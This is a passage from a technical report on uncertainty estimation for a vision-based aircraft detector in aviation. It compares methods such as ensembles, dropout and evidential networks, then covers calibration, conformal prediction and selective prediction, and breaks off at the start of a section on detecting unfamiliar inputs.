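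Developers can also train a network to predict a limit that the true value should rarely exceed. To predict the 95th percentile, for example, they use a loss that grows 19 times as fast when the prediction is too low as when it is too high.

Either method adds a few output numbers and almost no computing time. But the network learns its variance from its errors on the training images, so if it has nearly memorised the boxes in those images, it learns a small variance. Cima and colleagues add that this approach makes sense only for inputs like those in training. Over snow, the network is extrapolating the variance as much as the box.

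### Bayesian networks, dropout and ensembles

Training normally ends with one set of weights, although many others would fit the data about as well. A Bayesian neural network works with a probability distribution over weights. Developers choose a prior p(w), the data D update it to p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w), and the prediction for an image x is an average over the result:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

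Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for 100 million weights. Practical methods use a simpler distribution over the weights, usually draw a few sets from it, and average the outputs. In variational inference, training adjusts a mean and a spread for every weight, so there are twice as many numbers to store. At run time, the computer draws perhaps ten sets of weights and runs the network once with each.

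The Laplace approximation estimates the uncertainty in a trained network's weights from how sharply the loss curves around them. The more steeply the loss rises in a direction, the more tightly the data constrain the weights in that direction. The approximation is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, and its covariance is the inverse of the curvature matrix, the Hessian. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) notes that the method needs no retraining but that the Hessian is difficult to compute. For 100 million weights, the Hessian has 10¹⁶ entries, so developers approximate it or apply the method only to the last layer. The method suits a detector that has already passed its tests because it leaves the weights unchanged.

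Monte Carlo dropout needs even less preparation if the network was trained with dropout, a common technique that switches off a random selection of units at each training step. Developers normally disable dropout after training, but here they leave it on, run the same image through the network ten or more times, and use the variation between the answers as a measure of the network's uncertainty. This method requires no extra weights, but every pass takes time. The amount of variation also depends on the share of units switched off, which the developers choose.

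To build a deep ensemble, developers train the whole network several times, often five, with different random starting weights and a different order of images each time. D'Amour and colleagues found that retrained copies with equal test scores can behave differently under new conditions, and an ensemble uses those differences to estimate uncertainty. The training, storage and computing required all grow with the number of copies.

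The copies can agree and still be wrong. If all five networks have learned to treat water as evidence of a helicopter, they will report one over an empty lake with high confidence and no disagreement.

With detectors, the software also has to match the boxes from different passes before averaging them. If three networks report an aircraft and two do not, it has to count the two absences as well. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested dropout and ensembles on nuScenes, a set of crowded street scenes, and grouped nearby boxes with a clustering algorithm. Both methods were less accurate than single-pass alternatives and gave worse uncertainty estimates, which were mostly overconfident. Extra passes did not help. Matching should be easier in the sky, where a tile rarely contains two aircraft. Several passes also have an advantage there, because a network that misses an aircraft produces no box and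 therefore no confidence value, but one network in five may still find it.

### Measuring distance from the training data

A single network can also base its uncertainty on how far an image lies from the training images, measured in the features it computes before its last layer. The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) does this by replacing the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from the data. With a single noise-free training point and the similarity function exp(−d²/2), the variance at distance d is 1 − exp(−d²), which is 0 at the training point, 0.63 at distance 1 and almost 1 at distance 3.

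This works only if different images have different features. Ordinary training can cause feature collapse, where the network gives an unfamiliar image nearly the same features as a familiar one because it never needed to tell them apart to predict the training labels. Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch the distances between images. In networks where each layer adds a small correction to its input, it also stops the layers from shrinking those distances to nothing. To check for collapse, Valentin proposes withholding part of the training data and examining where the features of the withheld images fall. For example, the aircraft detector's developers could withhold all the snow images.

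The constraint adds little overhead at run time, but developers have to build it in before training. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) tested the constraint and found that it improved four methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network's features but made no difference to ensembles or dropout.

Distance from the training data is a poor way to detect new combinations of familiar values. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on the chemistry of white wines, then used the models' epistemic uncertainty to pick out red ones. SNGP separated the two almost perfectly (AUC 0.98). When the comparison included only red and white wines equally far from the training data, its AUC fell to 0.55, barely better than guessing, while an ensemble reached 0.67. By analogy, a detector trained on snow and low sun separately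 might not flag the two together as unfamiliar.

### Evidential networks

An evidential network also needs only one pass. It outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, rather than a single set. For classification, this is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter αₖ per class. The predicted probability of class k is αₖ/S, where S is the sum of the α values. S works like a count of the examples that support the prediction. Outputs of (2, 2) and (200, 200) both give a 50% probability of rotorcraft, but the standard deviation of that probability is 0.22 for the first and 0.025 for the second. A low S is meant to indicate epistemic uncertainty.

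Critics object that nothing in the training data indicates what S should be. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, examine two kinds of training loss. One depends only on the average class probabilities, so (2, 2) and (200, 200) score the same. The other averages the loss over the whole distribution and is lowest when the distribution shrinks to a point and S is infinite. Developers add a penalty to prevent such results, so the reported uncertainty depends partly on how strong they make the penalty. Jürgens and colleagues conclude that the distribution an evidential network produces does not reflect how much its predictions would vary if developers retrained it on fresh samples of data.

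Shen and Wornell (2024) point out in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that the epistemic uncertainty that evidential deep learning methods supposedly measure remains even with infinite data, when by definition it should disappear. They think the methods work better as detectors of unusual inputs.

Defenders of evidential networks can reply that many uses only need inputs ranked by how uncertain the network is about them. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) found that these networks were considerably better than other methods at predicting which of their ImageNet answers were wrong. But they were less accurate, and their advantage disappeared when the test excluded each method's most uncertain images and scored the rest.

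Other researchers have tried to fix the method. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) derives the loss from Bayesian principles and caps the evidence a network can output. The cap prevents extreme overconfidence but does not by itself make S grow at the right rate as data accumulate. Shen and Wornell suggest combining evidential outputs with sampled models, but this loses much of the saving in computing time.

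### How the methods compare

The most relevant recent figures for the aircraft detector come from *GroupEnsemble* (2026), which compares methods on a transformer-based object detector. Its new method obtains several sets of detections from one network. The results below are for Cityscapes street scenes. Detection quality is scored out of 100, taking into account the stated uncertainty in each box's class and position.

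| Method | Detection quality | Average precision | Time per image | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single detector | 9.4 | 37.8 | 10.7 ms | 43.2 million |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 18.9 | 38.5 | 18.4 ms | 43.2 million |
| Deep ensemble | 19.3 | 38.8 | 53.4 ms | 89.3 million |
| New method with dropout | 21.4 | 39.2 | 18.4 ms | 43.5 million |

Dropout improved results almost as much as the ensemble did, in about a third of the time. When the team added artificial fog to the scenes, the single detector's average precision fell to 26.1, but the two sampling methods still scored nearly twice as high as it did on detection quality. Part of that gap probably arises because an ordinary detector doesn't estimate the uncertainty in a box's position. A detector that predicts variances would have been a stronger baseline.

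In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared uncertainty methods for classification on ImageNet, using the same type of network and averaging three runs. An ordinary single network was highly competitive when each method could decline its most doubtful images. Deep ensembles and several other methods clearly beat it at detecting images of a quite different kind. Evidential networks did worse than the single network at declining images and were among the worst at detecting unfamiliar ones.

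These comparisons judge uncertainty estimates by how useful they are for some task, because nobody knows the true uncertainty for a photograph. Wizgall and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the inputs from 13 real tabular datasets and generating the answers from known random functions with known noise. They could then calculate the correct uncertainties and compare them with the estimates of 17 methods. The rank correlations were between 0.42 and 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty, but only between 0.16 and 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. SNGP and another method based on Gaussian processes did best, and evidential networks were among the worst.

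Every method's epistemic estimate matched the spread of plausible functions better than it matched the model's expected error. Disagreement between models can show that the data allow several possibilities, but it does not reveal a mistake that all the models share. The experiment used small tables and no images, so its ranking of the methods may not hold for the detector.

The best method also depends on the task. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 methods on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images with about fifty human labels each. It ranked the methods by how well they identified avoidable error, the part of the error that a perfect model would not make. That ranking had a correlation of only 0.18 with the ranking for spotting slightly unusual images, and 0.04 with the ranking for spotting very unusual ones. An applicant therefore has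 little reason to expect that a method which recognises unusual images will also find avoidable errors on ordinary ones.

### Whether the two kinds can be separated

The entropy formula's estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty may not measure different things. Mucsányi and colleagues applied the formula to twelve methods on ImageNet and found rank correlations between the two estimates of 0.78 to 0.99. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.91 for a Bayesian network.

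*Position* (2025), which argues for rethinking uncertainty in language-model agents, concludes that nobody can separate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty exactly. It cites evidence that aleatoric estimates detect unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic ones, and that epistemic estimates predict disagreement between human annotators about as well as aleatoric ones.

One cause may be that most datasets have a single label per image. Suppose half of a group of similar specks are labeled "rotorcraft" and half "drone". The specks may be ambiguous, or there may be a visible detail that separates them and that the network has not learned. Single labels are consistent with both. With two independent labels per image, the labels would often differ if the specks were ambiguous and would agree if the detail existed. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) applies this idea to numerical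 predictions. On artificial data, its model could not distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty with one label per input, and the paper proposes training on two.

Others reply that strong correlation does not prove failure. Paplhám and colleagues used the fifty labels per image in CIFAR-10H to estimate the true components and found that these were themselves correlated at 0.87. Wizgall and colleagues, who include Mucsányi, defined epistemic uncertainty as the spread of plausible functions and found an average true correlation of 0.42. The estimates from an ordinary ensemble had a correlation of 0.36, and those from dropout 0.50. They judged the problem less severe under this definition than earlier work had suggested. When they defined epistemic uncertainty as the model's expected error, the estimates were generally more correlated than the true components.

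A low correlation does not prove success either, because two uncorrelated estimates can both be wrong. *HybridFlow* (2025) presents its low correlations as a sign of good separation, but Wizgall and colleagues found that the methods with the least excess correlation were not the ones with the most accurate estimates. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that existing datasets do not include the true aleatoric uncertainty, so researchers usually cannot check whether their estimates are accurate. An earlier comparison by Valdenegro-Toro and Mori (2022), cited in *VOLTA* (2026), ranked ensembles as the best of four methods, but this ranking does not show how good ensembles are in absolute terms.

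Using two uncertainty estimates instead of one seems to improve decisions only slightly so far. Paplhám and colleagues found two datasets, one of pigs and one of trees, on which total error and avoidable error clearly ranked the images differently. Even there, combining a method's two estimates brought it only 4% and 9% closer to the best possible result than using the better estimate alone. Hofman and colleagues used uncertainty to choose which examples to label next, a task for which epistemic uncertainty should be ideal. Total uncertainty worked at least as well, and on tabular data most methods did no better than random choice.

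The detector's developers therefore have little reason to base a safety claim on the split. If they suspect the network is uncertain over snow because it was trained on too few snow images, they can add more, retrain, and check whether its errors and its uncertainty both fall on snow images not used in training.

### What certifiable hardware allows

An uncertainty method has to run on the aircraft's own computer. Cima and colleagues estimate that a detector processing six 12-megapixel images per second needs about 10 trillion operations per second. The table applies that figure to the main methods, for a network with 100 million weights.

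| Method | Weights to store | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted variance or evidential outputs | About 100 million | About 10 trillion |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10 full passes | 100 million | 100 trillion |
| A Gaussian for every weight, 10 samples | 200 million | 100 trillion |
| Ensemble of 5 | 500 million | 50 trillion |

If the computer has no spare capacity, an ensemble of five networks cuts the frame rate from 6 to 1.2 per second. Two light aircraft approaching head-on at 120 knots each close by about 21 metres between images at the higher rate and 103 metres at the lower. Developers can save time by sampling only the last few layers, because the computer then runs the earlier layers only once. But this would capture less of the uncertainty in the features that the earlier layers compute.

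Buying a faster chip is harder in aviation than elsewhere. According to Cima and colleagues, the processors that come with certification evidence are too slow for this kind of network, and the graphics processors that are fast enough come with too little documentation. Daedalean signed confidentiality agreements with manufacturers but still got only enough information for the most basic safety analysis. It prefers programmable logic chips, whose circuits its engineers can specify and inspect.

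Certification also requires evidence that the computer will always finish in time. A fixed number of passes keeps the amount of work constant, but a graphics processor's speed may vary with temperature and supply voltage. Manufacturers disable faulty regions of large chips before selling them, so two chips sold as the same product can take different amounts of time to do the same task.

Random sampling makes results harder to repeat. With Monte Carlo dropout, the same image can produce a bounding box on one run and none on the next, which complicates testing and accident investigation. Developers can solve this by choosing the patterns of switched-off units in advance and storing them. This gives an ensemble of fixed networks that share weights, and testers can examine each one. Masksembles works this way. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues,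 2022) lists it as a mixture of dropout and ensembles.

A network with fixed weights can still give different outputs for the same input, because floating-point rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions, and a graphics processor may change that order between runs. Integer arithmetic removes this effect, and Daedalean's networks use 8-bit integers. But an 8-bit confidence value has only 256 levels, so rounding can hide differences of less than about 0.004 between ensemble members.

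Cima and colleagues mention that video provides repeated measurements without extra passes. Successive images show the same aircraft from almost the same angle, so software can correct for the motion and treat the variation between boxes as uncertainty. This works for noise that changes from frame to frame, but it would not reveal a gap in the training data, such as a lack of snowy scenes, because the same network processes every frame and the snow is in all of them.

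## Testing whether the uncertainty figures are right

If a detector is calibrated, about 900 of every 1,000 boxes with a confidence of 0.9 are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this condition as

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

### Expected calibration error

Few boxes have exactly the same confidence, so developers sort them into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its boxes that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of boxes n_b in each bin:

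ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |share right in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here is an invented result for 1,000 boxes.

| Confidence | Boxes | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 700 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.12. The detector is overconfident overall, since its average confidence is 0.86 but only 76% of its boxes are right. In the lowest bin, however, it is underconfident. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest also looking at the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.20 here.

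Chance affects all of these numbers. If a perfectly calibrated detector has 100 boxes in a bin at 0.9, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy will average about 0.024 by chance alone. The choice of bins matters too, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while other researchers use up to 100 bins with equal numbers of images. ECE figures from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

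For a detector, the ECE also depends on how closely a box must overlap the labelled one to count as correct. The ECE covers only the boxes the detector reports, so a perfectly calibrated detector can still miss half the traffic.

### Calibrated but useless

Suppose 10% of the test tiles contain an aircraft. A program that ignores the image and outputs 0.1 for every tile is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0, because 10% of the tiles with that value do contain an aircraft. But its output can't help a pilot tell which tiles contain one.

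Developers can detect this with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of an aircraft and y is 1 if there is one and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. The constant program scores 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. Suppose a network outputs 0.82 for a tenth of the tiles and 0.02 for the rest, and aircraft appear in 82% of the first group and 2% of the second. Its ECE is also 0, but its Brier score is 0.032.

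The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If that probability is q, the expected score for stating p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p = q. The average of |p − y| looks similar but is not proper. If q is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.42 and stating 1 gives 0.30, so the rule rewards overconfidence.

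Another proper rule is the logarithmic score, −ln of the probability given to the true answer, which is also the usual training loss. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) points out that the logarithmic score can overemphasise very small probabilities, while the Brier score is insensitive to rare events. If one tile in 1,000 contains an aircraft, a program that always outputs 0 has a Brier score of 0.001, and one that always outputs 0.001 has a Brier score of 0.000999. The first program's logarithmic score is infinite, because it gave a probability of 0 to an aircraft that was there. A safety test of a detector should therefore include the logarithmic score, along with the ECE to show whether the confidence is too high or too low.

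### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct a miscalibrated network after training. Developers divide all the raw scores by one number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T)

Dividing raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 by a temperature, T, of 2 lowers the top probability from 0.67 to 0.51. Developers choose the T that gives the best logarithmic score on labelled images the network did not train on. The order of the classes stays the same, so the network's answers do not change.

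Guo and colleagues found that a small 1990s-style network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while a modern 110-layer network was far too confident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, temperature scaling reduced the larger network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction, with thousands of adjustable numbers, raised the ECE from 16.5% to 25.5% because it overfitted the held-out images.

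Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested 180 image classifiers and found that some of the most accurate, including Vision Transformers, were also among the best calibrated. For several years, many researchers had concluded from the earlier work that more accurate networks are more overconfident. The amount of training data did not explain why some models were better calibrated than others. For one model, the ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185 whether the initial training set had 1.3 million or 300 million images. For a larger model in the same family, it varied between 0.024 and 0.031 without rising or falling steadily as the training set grew.

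The pattern changed again with three newer types of network, which are underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs, according to *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025). One of them, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than a Vision Transformer (86.2% compared with 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (0.094 compared with 0.038). Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016.

Hekler and colleagues retrained several of these networks on four sets of medical images and found a different ranking, with convolutional networks the best calibrated on all four. An applicant therefore cannot infer a detector's calibration from its architecture or published ImageNet results, and has to measure it on aircraft images.

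### Calibration when conditions change

A calibration temperature fitted on clear summer images may be wrong for hazy ones. The standard reference on this problem is the 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, who applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to ImageNet photographs at five strengths each. They measured the ECE of several methods on all 80 versions.

| Method | Median ECE | ECE exceeded in a quarter of versions |
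|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling helped on average, but less than dropout or ensembles did. In a separate test on a network that predicts ad clicks, temperature scaling worsened calibration, raising the median ECE on shifted data from 0.097 to 0.113.

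Those networks are now old, and newer ones can be underconfident. Hekler and colleagues found that the ECE of the underconfident networks fell as distortion increased, because a distribution shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, which at first cancels out the underconfidence. Temperature scaling removes the underconfidence before the shift occurs. It raised the ECE of EVA, one of the newer networks, by 0.018 at the second-strongest level of distortion and by 0.034 at the strongest. Developers who correct an underconfident detector on clear images may therefore make it overconfident in haze.

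The most relevant recent evidence for a camera on an aircraft comes from satellite and aerial images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) froze the weights of 16 image networks and trained a small classifier on the features from each. Average accuracy was 84% on clean images. With simulated cloud, it fell to 34% at the third of five levels and 15% at the fifth, where cloud covered the whole image. Confidence fell far less than accuracy, and at the fifth level the ECE ranged from 0.32 for the best network to 0.82 for the worst.

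Temperature scaling and ensembles could not offset this. A classifier based on a Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud, but tripled it on clean images. The result for ensembles seems to contradict that of Ovadia and colleagues, but they trained ten complete networks, whereas Lehmann and colleagues trained five small classifiers on the same fixed features. If cloud made those features misleading, all five classifiers would have been affected.

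The two groups that compared many models also disagree on whether good calibration on ordinary images predicts good calibration under shift. Minderer and colleagues found that it did across types of network. In the satellite study, the networks' calibration rankings on clean images were almost unrelated to their rankings under medium cloud (rank correlation 0.07). One likely reason is that the networks were so similar on clean images that their order was partly chance. Developers choosing between detectors with similar scores on clean images would have the same problem, so they should compare the detectors directly on hazy images.

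Cima and colleagues warn that an average over the whole operational design domain (ODD) can hide weak performance in part of it. Valentin proposes repeating the calibration test on subgroups that share a meaningful property, such as low sun or snow for the aircraft detector. If the detector is overconfident by 0.1 over snow and underconfident by 0.1 over water, a test set with equal numbers of snow and water images could give an overall expected calibration error (ECE) near 0 because the two errors cancel.

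### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction replaces a confidence value with a set of classes or a range of positions that contains the truth at a chosen rate. It works with any network and does not assume that the network's scores are accurate. The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs labelled examples that were not used in training.

Suppose the detector reports the horizontal position of an aircraft's centre, and the developers want a range that contains the true position 95% of the time.

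1. They freeze the network and collect 999 labelled images, one from each of 999 flights.
2. For each image, they calculate a score that is larger when the network is more wrong. Here it is the distance in pixels between the reported and the true position.
3. They sort the 999 scores and take the 950th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 6 pixels.
4. In flight, the software reports the network's position plus or minus 6 pixels.

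For n scores and an error target α, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950.

This works because a new flight's score, ranked with the other 999, is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 if all 1,000 flights are independent and come from the same distribution. The new score is no larger than the threshold exactly when its rank is 950 or lower, which has a probability of 950/1,000, or 95%. Ties can only raise this probability.

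The argument assumes only that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 scores is equally likely. A poor network has larger scores, so its ranges are wider, but they still contain the truth at the chosen rate.

The developers can get ranges of varying width by dividing each distance by the standard deviation the network predicts. For classification, the score can be 1 minus the probability the network gives the true class. If the threshold is 0.85, the software reports every class with a probability of at least 0.15. Probabilities of 0.67 for rotorcraft, 0.24 for fixed-wing and 0.09 for drone would give the set {rotorcraft, fixed-wing}.

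The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new flights. For any one set of 999, the true rate is typically within about 1.4 percentage points of 95%. An error target of 10⁻⁵ requires far more data, at least 99,999 calibration flights, because with fewer the formula gives a rank higher than the number of scores.

If the developers calculate scores only for aircraft that the detector found, the guarantee covers only those aircraft. They can include missed aircraft by giving each one an infinite score. But if the detector misses 50 or more of the 999 aircraft, the 950th smallest score is infinite, and so is the range. Conformal prediction therefore cannot locate 95% of aircraft when the detector misses more than 5% of them.

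### What a 95% average can hide

Suppose 5% of flights are at dusk, and the ranges contain the true position on only half of them. If the ranges are right on 97.4% of the other flights, the overall rate is

0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 97.4% = 95%

The guarantee holds, but a pilot flying at dusk has a range that is wrong half the time. What the pilot would want is a rate of 95% for each image:

P(truth in range | image = x) ≥ 95%, for every x

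No method can usefully guarantee this without assumptions about the data. Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that if the inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees it for every possible distribution must give ranges of infinite expected length at almost every input. This is because a finite dataset almost never contains the exact image x. The true position could be quite different in a tiny region around x without changing the calibration data, so a method that has to allow for every such case can't exclude any position.

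A weaker aim is 95% for every group that makes up at least 5% of flights, whatever defines the group. A crude way to achieve this is to raise the overall target to 99.75%. Errors would then occur on 0.25% of all flights, so even if they all happened at dusk, they would affect at most 5% of dusk flights. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved in 2021 that no method can do much better than this without further assumptions. For the detector, the higher target would mean much wider ranges on every flight.

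Other remedies give up some generality in return for narrower ranges.

**Group-wise thresholds.** Developers choose the groups in advance and calculate a separate threshold for each. With 999 dusk flights and 999 daytime flights, each group gets its own 95% guarantee. The software must identify which group applies. It can calculate dusk from time and position, but would have to judge haze from the image. Each group also needs its own calibration data. A group's guarantee does not extend to smaller groups within it, such as dusk over snow.

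**Weighted thresholds.** If the mix of conditions in service differs from the mix in the calibration data, developers can weight the calibration scores used to set the threshold. Each score's weight is its condition's share in service divided by that condition's share in the calibration data. Suppose 5% of the calibration flights are hazy but an operator's valley is hazy half the time. Each hazy score then gets a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10, and each clear one 0.5/0.95 = 0.53. The method assumes that these ratios are right and that the detector's errors are the same size in the valley's haze as in the calibration haze. It cannot help with snow if no calibration image contains any. It also makes half of the total weight depend on about 50 hazy flights.

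**Adaptive thresholds.** Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021 that software adjust the error target after each prediction:

new target = old target + γ(α − error)

where the error is 1 if the last range missed the truth and 0 if not. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the target by 0.0095, which widens the next range, and a success raises it by 0.0005. The two balance when one range in 20 misses. This controls the long-run error rate even if the data are not exchangeable. But the misses can still come in runs, and the software has to learn the true position soon after each prediction. In flight, it could do so only for aircraft that transmit their position. An applicant would also have to explain why a system that changes its own settings after approval remains safe.

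Video also breaks exchangeability, because frames from one flight resemble one another more than they resemble frames from a new flight. The example therefore uses one image per flight.

### Declining to answer

In selective prediction, the system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and leaves the other cases to a person or a backup. Developers choose the threshold with a risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among the answered cases (risk) against the share of cases answered (coverage). The figures below are for an invented example in which a network identifies the types of 1,000 aircraft.

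| Minimum confidence | Answered (coverage) | Wrong | Error rate (risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 (100%) | 100 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 900 (90%) | 54 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 700 (70%) | 14 | 2% |
| 0.99 | 400 (40%) | 2 | 0.5% |

With a perfect ranking, all 100 errors would have the lowest confidence, and the error rate would reach zero at 90% coverage. Researchers measure a network's shortfall by the area between its curve and this ideal one. The right-hand end of the table needs the most caution, because two errors in 400 answers support only a claim that the error rate is below about 1.6%, at 95% confidence. If developers use the same images to choose the threshold and to estimate the error rate, the estimate will tend to be too low.

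Selective prediction depends on whether confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, not on calibration. A program that always outputs 0.1 is calibrated if 10% of cases are positive, but its output cannot rank them. With two classes, temperature scaling changes the confidence values but not their order, so the curve of error rate against the share of cases answered stays the same.

Declining the least confident answers doesn't remove errors that the network makes with high confidence. Lehmann and colleagues found that such errors remained in their satellite networks when the data differed from the training data. If a network with 15% accuracy declined a tenth of its answers, 83% of the rest would be wrong even with a perfect ranking. Ovadia and colleagues report a similar problem with DNA sequences, in a test that mixed known and unknown types of bacteria. Even the best method got fewer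 than 65% of answers right among those with at least 90% confidence. Systems therefore need a separate check for unfamiliar inputs.

Abstaining is also harder for a detector than for a classifier. A doctor who receives a scan marked as undecided knows to look at it, but a pilot who sees an empty display will assume that the sky is clear. The display therefore has to show when the detector's result is uncertain. If this warning appears on 30% of flights, pilots may stop paying attention to it.

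### Deriving uncertainty requirements from the system's needs

Calibration, conformal ranges and risk-coverage curves all produce numbers, but none of them shows what number is good enough. Sicking and colleagues propose a way to work this out from what the whole system needs, which they call tailored uncertainty estimation. It has five steps:

1. Record what the uncertainty estimate is for and under which conditions it must work.
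2. Turn each need into acceptance criteria that developers can test.
3. Choose an estimation method that could meet them.
4. Decide how thoroughly to test each criterion.
5. Run the tests, and go back to an earlier step if they fail.

The conditions in the first step should usually be wider than the model's own ODD. The aircraft detector does not have to find traffic in fog, but its uncertainty should rise there. An uncertainty estimate that only helps engineers monitor the system should be right on average, but if it triggers a warning, a slight overestimate may be welcome as a safety margin.

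Each quantitative criterion in the second step specifies the data, the measure of quality and the threshold. Suppose the safety assessment for the aircraft detector allows an error without a warning in at most 1 encounter in 1,000, and the detector makes errors in 20 in every 1,000. The uncertainty estimate must then trigger a warning for at least 19 of those 20 errors, or 95%. This assumes that pilots always respond to the warning by looking outside. With some other invented requirements, the criteria might be as follows.

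| Data | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions in the ODD | Share of errors with a warning | At least 95% |
| All conditions in the ODD | Share of encounters with a warning | At most 5% |
| Low sun, traffic within 2 km | Share of true positions inside the 95% range | At least 93% |
| Fog, outside the ODD | Share of images with a warning | At least 99% |

The second row is needed because a system that always gives a warning would meet the criteria in the first and last rows. Sicking and colleagues advise having different experts write criteria independently, and checking whether a system could meet every criterion without serving its purpose. For example, a system can achieve a low overall ECE by giving the same estimate for every input.

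These criteria also rule out methods that give only a confidence value for each box, because the errors in the first row include missed aircraft, which have no box. The developers would need an uncertainty estimate for the whole image, or an ensemble.

Sicking and colleagues describe four levels of testing. The first checks technical basics such as processing time and how the software handles invalid values. The second uses global tests to measure average quality inside and outside the ODD. The third examines subsets and single cases, including the worst underestimates of uncertainty and scenes that experts consider critical. The fourth covers more complex properties and new test methods. An estimate that passes the global tests can still fail on a subset, as the dusk example shows.

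Setting the thresholds is the weakest part of the procedure. Sicking and colleagues acknowledge that deriving a figure for one network from a requirement on the whole system involves qualitative judgement and additional assumptions. The tests can also be large. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of errors trigger a warning, the developers need to see 59 errors in a row trigger one. At an error rate of 2%, that takes about 3,000 encounters, and each condition with its own criterion needs the same number again.

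## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

The last example criterion, a warning on 99% of foggy images, is hard to meet with confidence values alone, because a network can give high confidence values for kinds of images absent from its training data. Researchers call inputs unlike the training data out-of-distribution (OOD). To detect them, engineers add a check that scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The check is usually part of a runtime monitor, a separate component that examines inputs or outputs during use and can trigger a fallback.

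### Outside the ODD, unfamiliar or wrong

An alarm can mean that the aircraft has left the operational design domain (ODD), that the image is unlike the training images, or that the detector is about to make a mistake. These conditions often occur separately.

| Input to the aircraft detector | Outside the ODD? | Unlike the training data? | Detector wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sky, 50 minutes before sunset | Yes | Hardly | Probably not |
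| Snow at noon, with no snow in the training images | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| A light aeroplane in plain view, with an eagle in the corner | No | Yes | Probably not |
| A light aeroplane head-on at 4 km in haze | No | No | Often |

Valentin gives the example of an image with an eagle in it. He points out that such an image could never have come from training data without eagles, yet the bird should not affect a good network.

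*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) draws similar distinctions for a traffic-sign reader in European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain (ODD). A rare European sign is inside it, but the training set may have too few examples. The model may also fail to learn a sign because the developers chose the training settings with the best overall score. The remedy is to restrict use in the first case, collect data in the second and retrain in the third.

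Ordinary software can often use the time, position and altitude to check whether a system is inside its operational design domain (ODD). No monitor can directly check whether the detector is wrong, because that would require the right answer. Most out-of-distribution (OOD) scores measure how much an input differs from the training data, and engineers use this as a proxy for error.

### How the scores work

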